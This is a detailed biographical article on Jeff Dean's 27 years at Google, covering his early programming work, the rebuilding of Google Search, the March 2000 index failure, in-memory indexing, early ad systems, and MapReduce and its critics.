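# Jeff Dean's 27 years at Google and what his 2026 departure ended

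## Who Jeff Dean is, and the ideas the work rests on

Jeff Dean, an American software engineer and Google's chief scientist, left the company on 6 August 2026 after 27 years. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean and several colleagues left to start their own company, Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor.

Dean is known first for software that lets thousands of ordinary computers work as one. He wrote much of it with a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat. From 2011 he applied the same approach to neural networks, the technique behind current AI models, and when he left Google he was a co-lead of Gemini, its main family of such models.

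### Before Google

Dean, born in Hawaii in 1968, wrote his first widely used program in high school. According to CDC's *The Epi Info™ Story*, he had a school internship at an insurance company in 1985, where he had to keep a large printer supplied with paper, and he asked his father for something harder to do. Andrew Dean, a public-health doctor, gave him the specifications for a data-entry program for epidemiologists. Jeff wrote it that March in Turbo Pascal, a programming language for personal computers, and it became part of Epi Info, free software for recording and analysing health data. EpiMonitor, an epidemiology newsletter, credits the original to Andrew Dean, his wife Consuelo Beck-Sagué, and Jeffrey, then 16. *Jeffrey Dean*, his personal page on Google's research site, still lists Epi Info among his most cited works.

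Dean took a degree in computer science and economics at the University of Minnesota in 1990, with one honours thesis on training neural networks in parallel and another on the economic impact of HIV/AIDS. The second thesis led to his next job, at the World Health Organization's AIDS programme, where he spent 1990 and 1991 and wrote software to model and forecast the pandemic. The CDC credits him and Tony Burton with the first version of Epi Map, a mapping program they developed in Geneva.

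Dean earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 1996 under Craig Chambers. He studied compilers, the programs that translate code written by people into instructions for a processor, and focused on object-oriented languages. In these languages, one command can run different pieces of code depending on the kind of object it is applied to. Looking up the right piece while the program runs takes time. A compiler that examines the whole program beforehand can often establish that only one piece is possible and insert a direct jump to it.

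From 1996 to 1999 Dean worked at a Palo Alto research lab of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), mostly on tools that measure where a processor's time goes. Lessie AI's *Chief Scientist, Google DeepMind and Google Research / Gemini Overall Co-Technical Lead*, a third-party profile that appears to reproduce his CV, adds that the tools traced delays to the individual instructions that caused them, and that Dean's methods for finding related web pages went to the team behind AltaVista, then a leading search engine. The profile also lists six months in 1999 at mySimon, a comparison-shopping company, which Dean's own page omits. There he built a crawler, which fetches web pages, and an index, which records which pages contain which words. If that is right, Dean had built a small search engine just before he joined Google.

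### Joining Google, and the partnership with Ghemawat

Accounts differ on how small Google was when Dean joined. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) calls him employee number 30. In his farewell post on X, reproduced on the same page, Dean says the company grew from 25 people to more than 190,000, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had 25 or 26 when he started (Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). *The Engineer Who Thought Google Needed to Double Its Data Centers* (2025) puts the number below 20. Google had eight employees in February 1999, according to its own early history.

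The figures of 25 and 30 can both be right, because employee numbers normally follow the order of hiring, while headcount drops whenever someone leaves. The figure below 20 has no first-hand support, and Dean himself has twice given the higher one. He dates his arrival to "mid-1999", and Lessie AI gives August. The safest account is that he joined in the middle of 1999, probably in August, as roughly the thirtieth hire at a company of about 25 people.

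Ghemawat followed in December. He had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked at another DEC lab, two blocks from Dean's, where the two were already writing code together. They shared one computer. Ghemawat usually typed while Dean sat beside him, reading the code as it appeared, objecting and proposing the next step. Many programmers think of this practice, called pair programming, as a check against mistakes, but Dean and Ghemawat also used it to design whole systems. Google normally has a second engineer review new code, but for these two the review was a formality because they had already gone over the code together as they wrote it.

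Dean and Ghemawat had different strengths. A former colleague recalled on the forum Hacker News that Dean always had a clever trick for making something a bit faster, and that Ghemawat would then find a version of the idea that other people could follow, or tell Dean that the trick would make the code too hard to maintain.

Both men rose to Senior Fellow, the top rank on Google's ladder for engineers, and as of 2018 nobody else held it. The rank recognises engineering and doesn't come with staff. Ghemawat managed no one, while Dean by then directed about 3,000 people. Pichai and Hassabis confirmed in their messages to employees, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Ghemawat still had the title when he left with Dean.

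### Clusters, failures and neural networks

A cluster is a set of many ordinary computers in a data centre, run by software as if they were one large machine. Google built clusters because buying large numbers of inexpensive computers was the most cost-effective way to get enough power for search, Dean told ACM, the computing society, in 2013. The parts were "somewhat unreliable", so software had to make the cluster as a whole reliable.

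The more computers a job needs, the more likely it is that one will fail before the job finishes. If a computer breaks down once in 1,000 days on average, the owner of one sees a failure about every three years, the operator of 1,000 sees about one a day, and the operator of 10,000 sees about ten. If failures are independent, a job that needs all 1,000 machines for a full day has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing without a breakdown. With 5,000 machines the chance is below 1%, so software that assumes working hardware will almost never finish the job.

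A distributed system is software that splits a job across many machines and keeps working when some of them fail. It has to detect a failure, usually because a machine stops answering, and give that machine's work to another. This is hard because a slow machine looks just like a failed one from the outside. The system also has to protect the data by keeping copies on several machines. If each of three machines is out of action 1% of the time, all three are out together one millionth of the time, provided that the failures are independent. Machines on the same power supply or network switch tend to fail together, so the system has to keep the copies on machines that don't share either.

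Copies also spread the load. An engineer who once ran Google Reader, the company's news-feed service, recalled in the discussion with Kenton that his database kept falling behind because it shared storage machines with a file that Dean maintained. When he mentioned this on a mailing list, Dean almost immediately raised the number of copies of that file from three to twelve, and the problem went away.

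Dean's later career focused on neural networks. A programmer normally writes out the rules a program follows, but a neural network is instead a very long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is made of layers of units, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training means finding good values for the weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error.

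A network with a single weight *w*, which predicts *w* times its input, is enough to show one step:

- The weight is 3, the input 2 and the right answer 10. The prediction is 6 and the squared error is 16.
- The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight lowers the error.
- With a step size of 0.05 the weight moves to 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The prediction becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

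Training a large model repeats this for billions of weights over an enormous number of examples, which is far more arithmetic than one computer can do in a reasonable time. The work therefore had to be split across many computers, which is why Dean's expertise in clusters came to matter so much to AI research.

### Dean's posts, 1999 to 2026

Dean's titles refer to jobs with quite different powers. A technical lead is responsible for a project's engineering decisions but doesn't necessarily manage the people on it. A research manager handles a group's hiring, promotions, and budgets, and answers for what its members do. Google's chief scientist sets technical direction for labs that other people run.

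In April 2023, Google merged its Brain team, which Dean had co-founded, with DeepMind, its London-based lab, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis announced the merger in *Google DeepMind*, which gave Dean "the elevated role of Google's Chief Scientist", reporting to Pichai. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, gave a less flattering account, based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, in which Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. The two accounts are compatible. Dean gave up running an organisation but kept a large say over the technology, since the same announcement chose him to lead Google's most important AI projects, starting with a series of multimodal models (models that handle images and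 sound as well as text). He was still a co-lead of Gemini when he left, as was Oriol Vinyals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.

Dean held his last title, chief scientist, for a little over three years, but some coverage of his exit applied it to his whole career. Herzlich (2026), in *Google's Jeff Dean — Chief Scientist for 27 Years — Leaving*, a New York Post article, called him Google's "chief scientist for nearly three decades". The same article later correctly gives 27 years as the length of his employment.

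Dean's earlier posts are harder to date because most of the short biographies that give his titles are undated. Google Research's *Four Googlers elected ACM Fellows* lists him as a Google Fellow, the rank below Senior Fellow, when he was elected in 2009. ACM still listed him in the Systems Infrastructure Group in May 2013, two years after he co-founded Google Brain. Stanford University's *Jeff Dean* lists him as a Senior Fellow and mentions the open-source release of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, so it dates from November 2015 or later. Two later biographies, Stanford HAI's *Jeff Dean* and Google's *Jeff Dean*, add the rank of senior vice president.

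| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1999, probably August | Joins Google as an engineer | Dean; Lessie AI |
| By 2009 | Google Fellow | Google Research |
| 2011 | Co-founder of Google Brain | Dean |
| By some point after November 2015 | Senior Fellow; head of Google Brain and of the wider Research and Machine Intelligence group | Stanford University |
| From April 2018 | Head of Google's AI division, with the rank of senior vice president in later biographies | Stanford HAI; Google |
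| April 2023 to August 2026 | Chief scientist, reporting to Pichai | Pichai and Hassabis |
| Until August 2026 | Co-lead of Gemini | Patel; Constantin |
| 6 August 2026 | Last day at Google | Search Engine Roundtable |

### Who gets the credit

Dean had co-authors on almost everything he is famous for. The 2004 paper on MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets, has two authors, Dean and Ghemawat. The 2006 paper on Bigtable, a storage system, has nine, and the 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model that preceded Gemini, has more than forty. An author list shows who took part, but seldom who had the idea or who wrote which piece of code, and most of the code is internal to Google.

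Dean's own descriptions help somewhat, because he distinguishes how much he contributed to each project. In the ACM interview he credited Google's distributed file system to "several of my colleagues", MapReduce to Ghemawat and himself, and the later storage systems to himself "and many other colleagues". On his research page he describes himself as "one of the primary designers and implementors" of the first TensorFlow, one of three people who built Google's first advertising system, and "one of many" who moved Google Translate to neural networks. The page also has a long list of work under research leadership, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. For that work he claims only to have steered the teams, "with many others". This is still his own account, and it is most credible where a co-author or a paper confirms it.

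The "Jeff Dean Facts" are jokes in the style of an older series about the actor Chuck Norris. In one, the speed of light was 35 miles an hour until Dean spent a weekend optimising it. Kenton built the site that collected them as an April Fool's prank in about 2008, using an unreleased version of a Google product. Colleagues submitted jokes anonymously and rated them out of five stars. Dean found out who was behind the site after an hour or two in the server logs. He later described the jokes to Patel as an April Fool's prank that had gone awry.

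Kenton's one regret is that the site was about Dean alone. He wrote that Dean and Ghemawat did everything together at the time, and that the site had the side effect of raising Dean above Ghemawat. He had picked Dean because Dean was easier to make fun of and because the name was easier to say, a reason that in retrospect felt to him "a little racist". Ghemawat replied in the same discussion that he was the quieter of the two anyway and was happy not to have a website.

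Another participant thought Ghemawat was the very slightly junior partner, based on an interview the pair had supposedly given to Patel. The participant had apparently confused Ghemawat with Noam Shazeer, who appeared with Dean in Patel's interview and had joined Google in 2000 with Dean as his mentor. Someone who had worked with both Dean and Ghemawat replied that neither was junior to the other and that he could not call either the better engineer.

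## Rebuilding Google Search, 1999 to 2003

When Dean arrived in 1999, Google's search engine still used code that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had written as graduate students at Stanford. Over the next few years Dean, Ghemawat and their colleagues rewrote it several times.

Google published no papers on most of this work, as Dean acknowledges on his research page, where he points readers to the slides of a conference talk. One exception is a six-page 2003 paper on Google's clusters by Dean, Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle. *The Jeff Dean Canon* (2026), an annotated reading list, summarizes the paper's argument as being that cheap machines with many copies of the data beat expensive ones. The other sources are talks, interviews and one long magazine profile. Dean's slides are good evidence of how the systems worked, but who did what is less certain because it depends on people's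 memories up to 25 years later.

### From web page to search result

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. First, a crawler collects pages. It starts with a few addresses, fetches those pages, adds the links it finds to a queue, and repeats the process with the queued pages until it has enough. It must avoid overloading any one site and choose which pages to fetch first. One way it can choose is by PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, which depends on how many pages link to it and how important those pages are.

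Indexing software then turns these pages into an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. Google's index also recorded where each word appeared on the page and whether it was in the title or in large type.

The last stage is serving, which means answering queries. In the design that Dean (2009), in *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems*, described for 1999, a search for "car parts" went roughly like this:

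1. A web server checked a cache, a store of recent answers. Typically 30 to 60% of lookups succeeded there.
2. If the answer was missing, the web server passed the query to the index servers. They fetched the lists for "car" and "parts", found the matching pages and scored them.
3. The index servers returned the numbers of the best pages, in order of score.
4. Document servers, which held the full text, supplied a title and a short extract for each page.
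5. The web server put the results together with any advertisements.

The index was too big for one machine, so Google split it by page into pieces called shards, each holding a full index of some of the pages. Every query had to go to every shard, but each shard could work alone and send back only its best results. Google could instead have split the index by word, with each shard holding the complete lists of pages for some of the words. A two-word query would then have needed at most two shards, but long lists would have had to cross the network before they could be compared.

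To handle more queries, Google kept several copies, or replicas, of each shard and split the traffic among them. The work of the index servers grows with the number of pages multiplied by the number of queries, so handling ten times the pages and ten times the queries takes a hundred times the work.

### The index failure of March 2000

In October 1999 the software that crawled the web and built the index stopped working. People could still search, but by March 2000 their results were five months out of date. (The failure may have started slightly later, since Dean's slides illustrate an update with an index labelled November 1999.) Meanwhile, Page and Brin were negotiating to supply search results to Yahoo, then a much bigger company, and had promised an index ten times as large.

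Six engineers moved into a makeshift war room. Craig Silverstein, Google's first employee, and Bogdan Cocosel, a systems engineer, spent four days and nights on the problem without finding the cause. Dean and Ghemawat noticed that some words were missing from the index and others were out of order. A search for "mailbox" returned nothing. They read through the code section by section and found no mistake. On the fifth day they looked at the raw ones and zeros of the index file and saw that a 0 had become a 1 in each misplaced word. The code was fine, but memory chips in the machines had corrupted the data.

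A single wrong bit can make a word impossible to find. Computers store the letter "m" as 01101101. If the second-last digit flips to 1, the result is 01101111, which is "o", and "mailbox" becomes "oailbox". The sorting program then files it among the words that begin with "o", so a search for "mailbox" among the words that begin with "m" finds nothing.

More expensive computers guard against this. The simplest protection, parity, adds one bit to each group of bits to record whether the number of ones is odd or even, so that a single flipped bit can be detected. Error-correcting memory uses several extra bits, which also let it identify the flipped bit and correct it. Google's early machines had neither. Dean told his 2009 audience that a terabyte of data sorted on them came out "mostly sorted", and that sorting it again gave a different mostly sorted result.

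Dean and Ghemawat wrote code to compensate for the faulty machines, and Google finished the new index soon afterwards. Dean's slides describe the lasting remedy, a file format with checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the data. The program that writes a record stores a checksum next to it, and the program that reads the record repeats the calculation. If the two numbers differ, the second program skips to the start of the next record, so the job still finishes and the index loses one record out of millions.

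Building an index took days, and a job that crashed had to start again from the beginning. At one point, only 1,200 of the 1,500 machines in Google's Santa Clara data centre worked. Dean and Ghemawat added checkpoints that saved the crawler's progress, so it could resume from the last save after a crash.

Google kept buying cheap parts and relied on software to deal with the failures. Checksums and checkpoints used a little computing time on every machine, but reliable components would have raised the price of every machine without preventing all crashes in larger clusters. MapReduce, the system Dean and Ghemawat later wrote to build the index, let programmers with no experience of handling machine failures use the same approach.

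### Moving the index from disk to memory

Once Google could build large indexes again, the disks became the limit. To read from a new place, a hard disk has to move an arm across a spinning platter and wait for the right spot to come round, a delay engineers call a seek. Dean later circulated a list of such delays called "numbers everyone should know". On that list, a disk seek takes about 10 milliseconds, about 100,000 times as long as the 100 nanoseconds or so needed to read from memory.

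Splitting the index made this worse because every shard needed at least one seek for each word in a query, however rare the word. A three-word query needed 30 seeks on 10 shards, or 0.3 seconds of disk time. On 60 shards, about the number that Dean's diagrams reach, it needed 180 seeks, or 1.8 seconds. The shards worked in parallel, so the user waited only about 30 milliseconds for the seeks, but Google still needed enough disks to provide the full 1.8 seconds of disk time for each query. A disk that spends 30 milliseconds on each query can handle only about 33 queries a second.

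Google handled rising traffic by adding replicas, and each new machine also added memory. In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a 1,000-gigabyte index is split into 50 shards of 20 gigabytes, and each machine has one gigabyte of memory.

| Copies of each shard | Machines | Total memory | Share of the index that fits in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 GB | 5% |
| 5 | 250 | 250 GB | 25% |
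| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 GB | 100% |

With 20 copies of the index, the machines Google needed to handle its traffic have enough combined memory to hold the whole index. The 20 machines that each kept the same 20-gigabyte shard on disk can each keep a different gigabyte of it in memory. In general, the index fits in memory once the number of copies times the memory per machine reaches the size of a shard.

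The system can now handle more queries a second, even though every query has to visit all 1,000 machines. The 20 copies on disk could together handle only about 670 three-word queries a second, or about 33 each. In memory, the three lookups take 0.3 microseconds. Even if each machine then spends a full millisecond scoring pages, the system handles 1,000 queries a second.

Over four days in 2001, Dean and Ghemawat showed that Google's index could be held in memory. According to Dean's slides, the new design dates from early that year. The biggest gains came on queries with common words. Dean's example was "circle of life", where the list of pages containing "of" includes a large share of all English pages and the old system had to read gigabytes from disk. By his figures, a machine reads a megabyte from memory in 250 microseconds, so a gigabyte takes a quarter of a second on one machine and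 a quarter of a millisecond split across 1,000.

Labnol's *Single Google Query uses 1000 Machines in 0.2 seconds*, a report on Dean's 2009 talk, says that the number of machines used for a query rose from 12 to 1,000. Dean's slides have "1000s of machines, not dozens", so the 12 is probably a rough figure.

The new design had drawbacks. If each machine is slow on one request in a thousand, a query that needs 12 machines has about a 1% chance of being delayed, and a query that needs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Routine maintenance jobs that ran at random times on different machines caused trouble for this reason. Google also had only one or a few copies of each page's index data, so a broken machine could make pages disappear from the results, and engineers made extra copies for important pages. The worst problem was "queries of death", which triggered a bug and crashed every machine they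 reached. Since each query now went to every machine, one such query could stop the whole system.

Moving the index into memory also changed how Google compressed it. Engineers had long stored the gaps between page numbers, so that 1,000, 1,003 and 1,010 became 1,000, 3 and 7, because smaller numbers need fewer bits. One disk-era format packed them so tightly that the index shrank by about 30%, which left less to read from disk. Once the index was in memory, the time a processor spent unpacking the numbers mattered more. A later format stored numbers in groups of four, with one byte in front to give the length of each. The numbers 1, 15, 511 and 131,071 take one, one, two and three bytes, so the group fits in eight bytes, including the extra one, instead of the usual 16. A processor could unpack about 400 million numbers a second this way, compared with 180 million for the standard method.

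Dean used the same idea again in 2007. He told Patel that Google's translation researchers had won a competition with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence because it made 100,000 disk seeks for each word. His account is consistent with the latency numbers, since 100,000 seeks of 10 milliseconds take about 17 minutes, and a 43-word sentence would therefore take about 12 hours. Dean spent two or three months working with the team to move the data into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

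### Five generations of search systems

Dean says on his research page that he helped design and implement five generations of Google's crawling, indexing and serving systems. He doesn't list them. In 2009 he counted "7 significant revisions" in ten years. His slides have diagrams of five designs, but the first is the 1997 Stanford project, which he didn't work on.

| Date | Design |
|---|---|
| 1997 | One set of index shards and one set of document shards |
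| 1999 | Replicas of every shard, cache servers and an advertising system |
| Early 2001 | Whole index in memory, with balancers that spread work over the machines in each shard |
| 2004 | A tree of servers: a root passes the query to parents, and parents pass it to leaves that hold the data |
| 2007 | A further layer on top, which sends the query to separate indexes for web pages, news, images, video, books and other material |

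The rewrites were frequent because traffic grew by about 20% a month in 1999 and 2000, a rate that multiplies traffic by ten in less than 13 months and by a hundred in about 25. Dean's rule was to design a system for about ten times the current load and to plan a replacement before the load reached a hundred times. Traffic also doubled overnight when Yahoo became a partner in July 2000. New machines alone couldn't keep up, and Dean estimated that the software had to improve by 10 to 30% every month.

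Some of the improvement came from very small changes. The outer part of a spinning disk passes under the read head faster than the inner part, so Google kept the index on the outer half and used the inner half only during updates. Dean and Ghemawat filled the idle half with ready-made results for words that people often searched for together, such as "new" and "york".

Dean also built tools for testing new ways of ranking pages. An engineer could try an idea offline on queries whose results people had rated, then on a small random sample of live traffic, before rewriting it to run fast enough for all users. Dean thought faster tests would let engineers run more experiments and so improve the rankings more.

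Dean's share of the work is hard to separate from other people's. Shazeer, whom Dean had mentored, told Patel that Dean knew how everything worked because "he had basically written everything". Dean replied that this was very kind. Silverstein had rewritten much of the founders' code before Dean came, and Dean described the search systems in his slides as "joint work with many, many people". Still, Wayne Rosing, who took over Google's hundred-person engineering team in November 2000, remembered Dean and Ghemawat as the leaders of the effort to make the machines work as one.

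### How much search grew

Dean gave growth figures in the 2009 talk and again in his August 2026 farewell message. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *谷歌AI权力格局一夜大洗牌！亲手搭起技术地基的27年老将Jeff Dean，离职创业* (2026), includes a Chinese translation of the message.

| Measure | 2009 talk, for 1999 to 2009 | Farewell message, for "a few years" |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | About 100 times more | 100 times more |
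| Queries | About 1,000 times more | 1,000 times more |
| Speed of index updates | About 10,000 times faster, from months to minutes | 10,000 times more frequent |
| Information kept per page | About 3 times more | Not given |
| Average response time | About 5 times shorter, from under 1 second to under 0.2 | Not given |
| Total computing power | About 1,000 times more | Not given |

The three figures in the message match the talk exactly, but the period doesn't. Ten years is more likely to be right, because Dean gave the dates when the work was recent. The "few years" may be loose memory or a translator's choice. The multipliers also indicate only the rough scale of the change, not a measurement at a particular date. *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems* (Dean, 2015), an updated talk under the same title, gave the same multipliers for 1999 to 2014, apart from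 a slightly better response time, yet Google's index and traffic can't have stood still for the extra five years.

By Dean's own rule, 100 times the pages and 1,000 times the queries meant 100,000 times the work for the index servers. Computing power grew about 1,000 times, so better software and caching had to supply the remaining factor of about 100, while each page carried more information and answers came back faster.

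### The first advertising systems

Dean and two colleagues built Google's first advertising server, which chose and delivered the ads. His diagram of the 1999 search system shows the ad server and the index servers connected to the same web server, so one query could produce both search results and the ads next to them.

That arrangement tied Google's income to its search engineering. Each query used machine time and gave Google one chance to show ads. Suppose a cluster costs $1 million a month and answers a billion queries, or a tenth of a cent each. If better software lets the same machines answer two billion, the cost per query halves, but an ad beside the results is worth as much as before. Dean and Ghemawat's new compression schemes alone roughly doubled the system's capacity. The Yahoo deal linked income to engineering more directly, because Google could win it only with an index that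 its broken software couldn't build in early 2000.

Dean later helped develop AdSense for Content, which places ads on other companies' websites. Readers of those sites haven't typed a query, so the system uses the text of the page to work out which ads might interest them, much as search uses a query to find relevant pages. Dean worked on the servers that delivered the ads and on the quality of the matching. In his farewell message, he counted both advertising systems, along with search, among the projects he treasured most.

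## MapReduce: processing data on thousands of machines, 2003 to 2014

By early 2003, Google's engineers had written hundreds of programs to process crawled web pages and server logs. A program might build part of the search index, count the pages on each site, or list the day's most frequent queries. Dean and Ghemawat explained in *MapReduce* (2004) that most of these calculations were simple, but the data was so large that each program had to run on hundreds or thousands of machines. The few lines that did the calculation were hard to find among the code for dividing the work, moving data, and handling failures.

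Dean and Ghemawat had already written such code for the crawler and the index. With MapReduce they put it in a library, so that other programmers could use it without writing it again. They wrote the first version in February 2003 and improved it substantially that August. They didn't explain in the paper which of them had done what. They thanked Josh Levenberg for extending the part of the library that programmers use, and Percy Liang and Olcan Sercinoglu for the software that assigned jobs to machines.

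### The Google File System

MapReduce depended on an earlier system, the Google File System, which stores very large files across a cluster. Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung described it in their 2003 paper, *The Google File System*. The system cuts each file into 64-megabyte blocks and usually keeps three copies of each on different machines. According to a 2014 summary of the paper, also titled *The Google File System*, the designers treated broken parts as normal and expected files of several gigabytes.

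Press accounts often credit Dean with the file system too. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), an article on Dean's departure, says he and Ghemawat published three papers between 2003 and 2006, on the file system, MapReduce and Bigtable. Ghemawat co-wrote all three, but Dean co-wrote only the last two. In the MapReduce paper, they thanked six colleagues, including Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung, for developing the file system.

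### Map and reduce

A programmer who uses MapReduce writes two functions. Both work on pairs made of a key, which is a label, and a value. Dean and Ghemawat gave their types as follows:

- map: (k1, v1) → list(k2, v2)
- reduce: (k2, list(v2)) → list(v2)

Map takes a key and its value, such as a document's name and text, and returns any number of new key-value pairs, which may have a different kind of key. The library then gathers all the values that share a key. Reduce takes one key with its list of values and combines the values, usually into a single result. Dean and Ghemawat took the idea from Lisp, a programming language from the late 1950s that has similar operations.

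To count words, map returns the pair (word, 1) for every word it finds, and reduce adds up the ones. With three short documents, the map step gives:

| Document | Text | Pairs from map |
|---|---|---|
| A | the cat sat | (the, 1), (cat, 1), (sat, 1) |
| B | the dog sat | (the, 1), (dog, 1), (sat, 1) |
| C | the cat ran | (the, 1), (cat, 1), (ran, 1) |

The library now sorts the nine pairs by key and brings equal keys together, a step called the shuffle. Reduce then runs once for each word:

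| Key | Values after the shuffle | Result of reduce |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| ran | 1 | 1 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 2 |
| the | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Three machines could process the three documents at the same time, because map handles each document separately. After the shuffle, five machines could do the five additions. The programmer has to write map so that it doesn't depend on any other document, and in return the library can split up the work, or repeat any part of it, regardless of what the functions compute.

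Other jobs need only small changes. If map returns (word, document) instead of (word, 1), and reduce sorts the documents, the output is a search index that lists documents A and C under "cat". If map returns (target, source) for every link on a page, reduce can list all the pages that link to a given page.

Common words create a lot of network traffic, because the count for every "the" in the collection has to be sent to the same machine. To reduce it, programmers can use a combiner, a function that adds up counts on the machine that produced them. If one machine handles both A and C, it sends (the, 2) once instead of (the, 1) twice.

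### How a job runs

1. The library cuts the input into pieces called splits, typically of 16 to 64 megabytes, and starts copies of the program on many machines. One copy is the master, which assigns the work, and the rest are workers.
2. The master gives each idle worker a map task, which means one split. It prefers a worker whose own disk already holds a copy of that split and otherwise looks for one nearby on the network.
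3. The worker runs map and writes the resulting pairs to its own disk in R groups, where R is the number of reduce tasks. The usual rule for choosing the group is hash(key) mod R. A hash function turns a key into a number, always the same number for the same key, and "mod R" takes the remainder after division by R.
4. Each reduce worker learns from the master where its groups are, fetches them from the map workers' disks and sorts the pairs by key.
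5. The reduce worker runs reduce on each key and writes the results to the Google File System.

The hash rule sends every "the" to the same reduce task without any communication between the map workers. The preference for local data in step 2 saved network bandwidth, which was the scarce resource. In a large job, most map workers read their input from their own disks instead of over the network.

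Google's engineers often ran jobs with 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks on 2,000 machines, or about 100 map tasks per machine. If a machine failed near the end of the map stage, 100 others could each repeat one of its tasks, so the delay was about one task long. Smaller tasks would have spread the load better, but the master needed about a byte of memory for every combination of a map task and a reduce task. A job of this size had a billion combinations, which took about a gigabyte, and the machines had two to four gigabytes each.

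The master regularly contacts every worker, and if one doesn't respond in time, the master gives its tasks to others. Map tasks that the lost worker had already finished must also run again, because their output was on its disk. The output of finished reduce tasks is in the shared file system, so those tasks don't need to be rerun.

A worker that stops responding may only be slow, so two workers can finish the same task. For a map task, the master ignores the second report. A reduce worker writes to a temporary file and gives it its final name only when the task is done, so exactly one complete version remains. As long as map and reduce always return the same output for the same input, the result is the same as if the job had run on a single machine without failures. One job finished even though network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes at a time.

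The master had no such protection. If it failed, the job stopped and the user had to restart it. Dean and Ghemawat accepted this because any one machine is unlikely to fail, even if failures are frequent across the cluster.

A single slow machine could also delay a whole job, because a job isn't finished until its last task is. A bad disk could cut reading speed from 30 megabytes a second to one, and a bug that switched off the processors' fast internal memory once slowed machines more than a hundredfold. When a job was nearly done, the master therefore started a backup copy of each remaining task and accepted whichever copy finished first. This typically increased the computing a job used by no more than a few percent.

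Repeating a task doesn't help if a bug makes the program crash on the same record every time. The library has an optional mode for this, in which a crashing worker sends the record's number to the master. After more than one crash on a record, the master has the next worker skip it. The job then continues without that record, an approach Google also took with the checksums in its index files.

### The 2004 tests

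Dean and Ghemawat tested the system on about 1,800 machines, each with two processors, 4 gigabytes of memory and two disks. In the main test, they sorted ten billion 100-byte records, about a terabyte, with a program that needed fewer than 50 lines of user code.

| Run | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 891 seconds | |
| No backup tasks | 1,283 seconds | 44% longer |
| 200 of 1,746 worker processes killed partway | 933 seconds | 5% longer |

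The second run is the clearest evidence that backup tasks help. After 960 seconds, only five of the 4,000 reduce tasks were unfinished, and those five delayed the end of the job by about another 300 seconds.

The third run was a milder test than losing 200 machines, which would have removed 11% of the job's computing power. Dean and Ghemawat killed only worker programs, and the cluster software immediately restarted them on the same machines, so the job lost finished work but kept its computing power. The tests also ran under favourable conditions, on a weekend afternoon when the cluster was mostly idle, and the sorting program had information about the key distribution built in. The normal run beat the benchmark's best published time of 1,057 seconds, but a general-purpose sort would have needed an extra pass over the data.

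The other test was a search for a rare three-character pattern in a terabyte of records. It took about 150 seconds, including about a minute of start-up.

In a set of 29,423 everyday MapReduce jobs that Google logged in August 2004, the average job used 157 machines, ran for 634 seconds and lost 1.2 workers, for a total of about 35,000 lost workers. The jobs used 79,186 machine-days. If each machine broke down once in 1,000 days, breakdowns would explain only about 80 of the losses, so most workers were probably lost for other reasons. Dean and Ghemawat later mentioned that Google's scheduling software killed tasks to make room for more urgent ones. Because MapReduce could repeat any task, Google could also fill its clusters with low-priority work and interrupt it at any time.

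Search indexing was the first large use of MapReduce. Engineers rewrote the indexing software as a series of five to ten MapReduce jobs over more than 20 terabytes of pages. One stage shrank from about 3,800 lines of code to about 700, and a change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one. These examples come from Dean and Ghemawat, who may have picked the best ones, but the system's spread inside Google also suggests that it made programming easier. Engineers had written almost 900 MapReduce programs by September 2004. In an updated version of the paper, Dean and Ghemawat (2008) put the number above 10,000, with 100,000 jobs a day processing more than 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes).

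### The database researchers' objections

As MapReduce became popular, two leading database researchers, David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker, attacked it in a blog post of 17 January 2008, *MapReduce: A major step backwards*. They compared it with parallel databases, which had been spreading tables over many machines since the 1980s. Users of such a database describe the result they want in a query language, SQL, and the software works out how to get it. The blog belonged to Vertica, a database company Stonebraker had co-founded, so he had a commercial interest in the argument, but he gave an academic motive. According to DBMS2's *Why the Great MapReduce Debate broke out* (2008), DeWitt had noticed university courses replacing the study of databases with that of MapReduce.

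DeWitt and Stonebraker made five complaints:

- MapReduce had no schema, a stored description of the fields in each record. Nothing stopped bad data from getting in, and programmers had to read each other's code to find out what a file contained.
- It had no indexes, so it had to read everything to find a few records. Its shuffle was also wasteful. With 1,000 map tasks and 500 reduce tasks it created 500,000 files, and the reduce workers would slow the disks down by competing to read them.
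- It wasn't new. Researchers had published its main techniques in the 1980s, and the database company Teradata had sold them for more than 20 years.
- It lacked most of the features of a modern database.
- It didn't work with the existing tools for databases, such as those for producing reports.

They praised its "excellent fault-tolerance" and thought that database designers could learn from it. Perspectives, a blog on large computer systems, agreed with many of the individual points, including that MapReduce lacked novelty, but not that it was a major step backwards.

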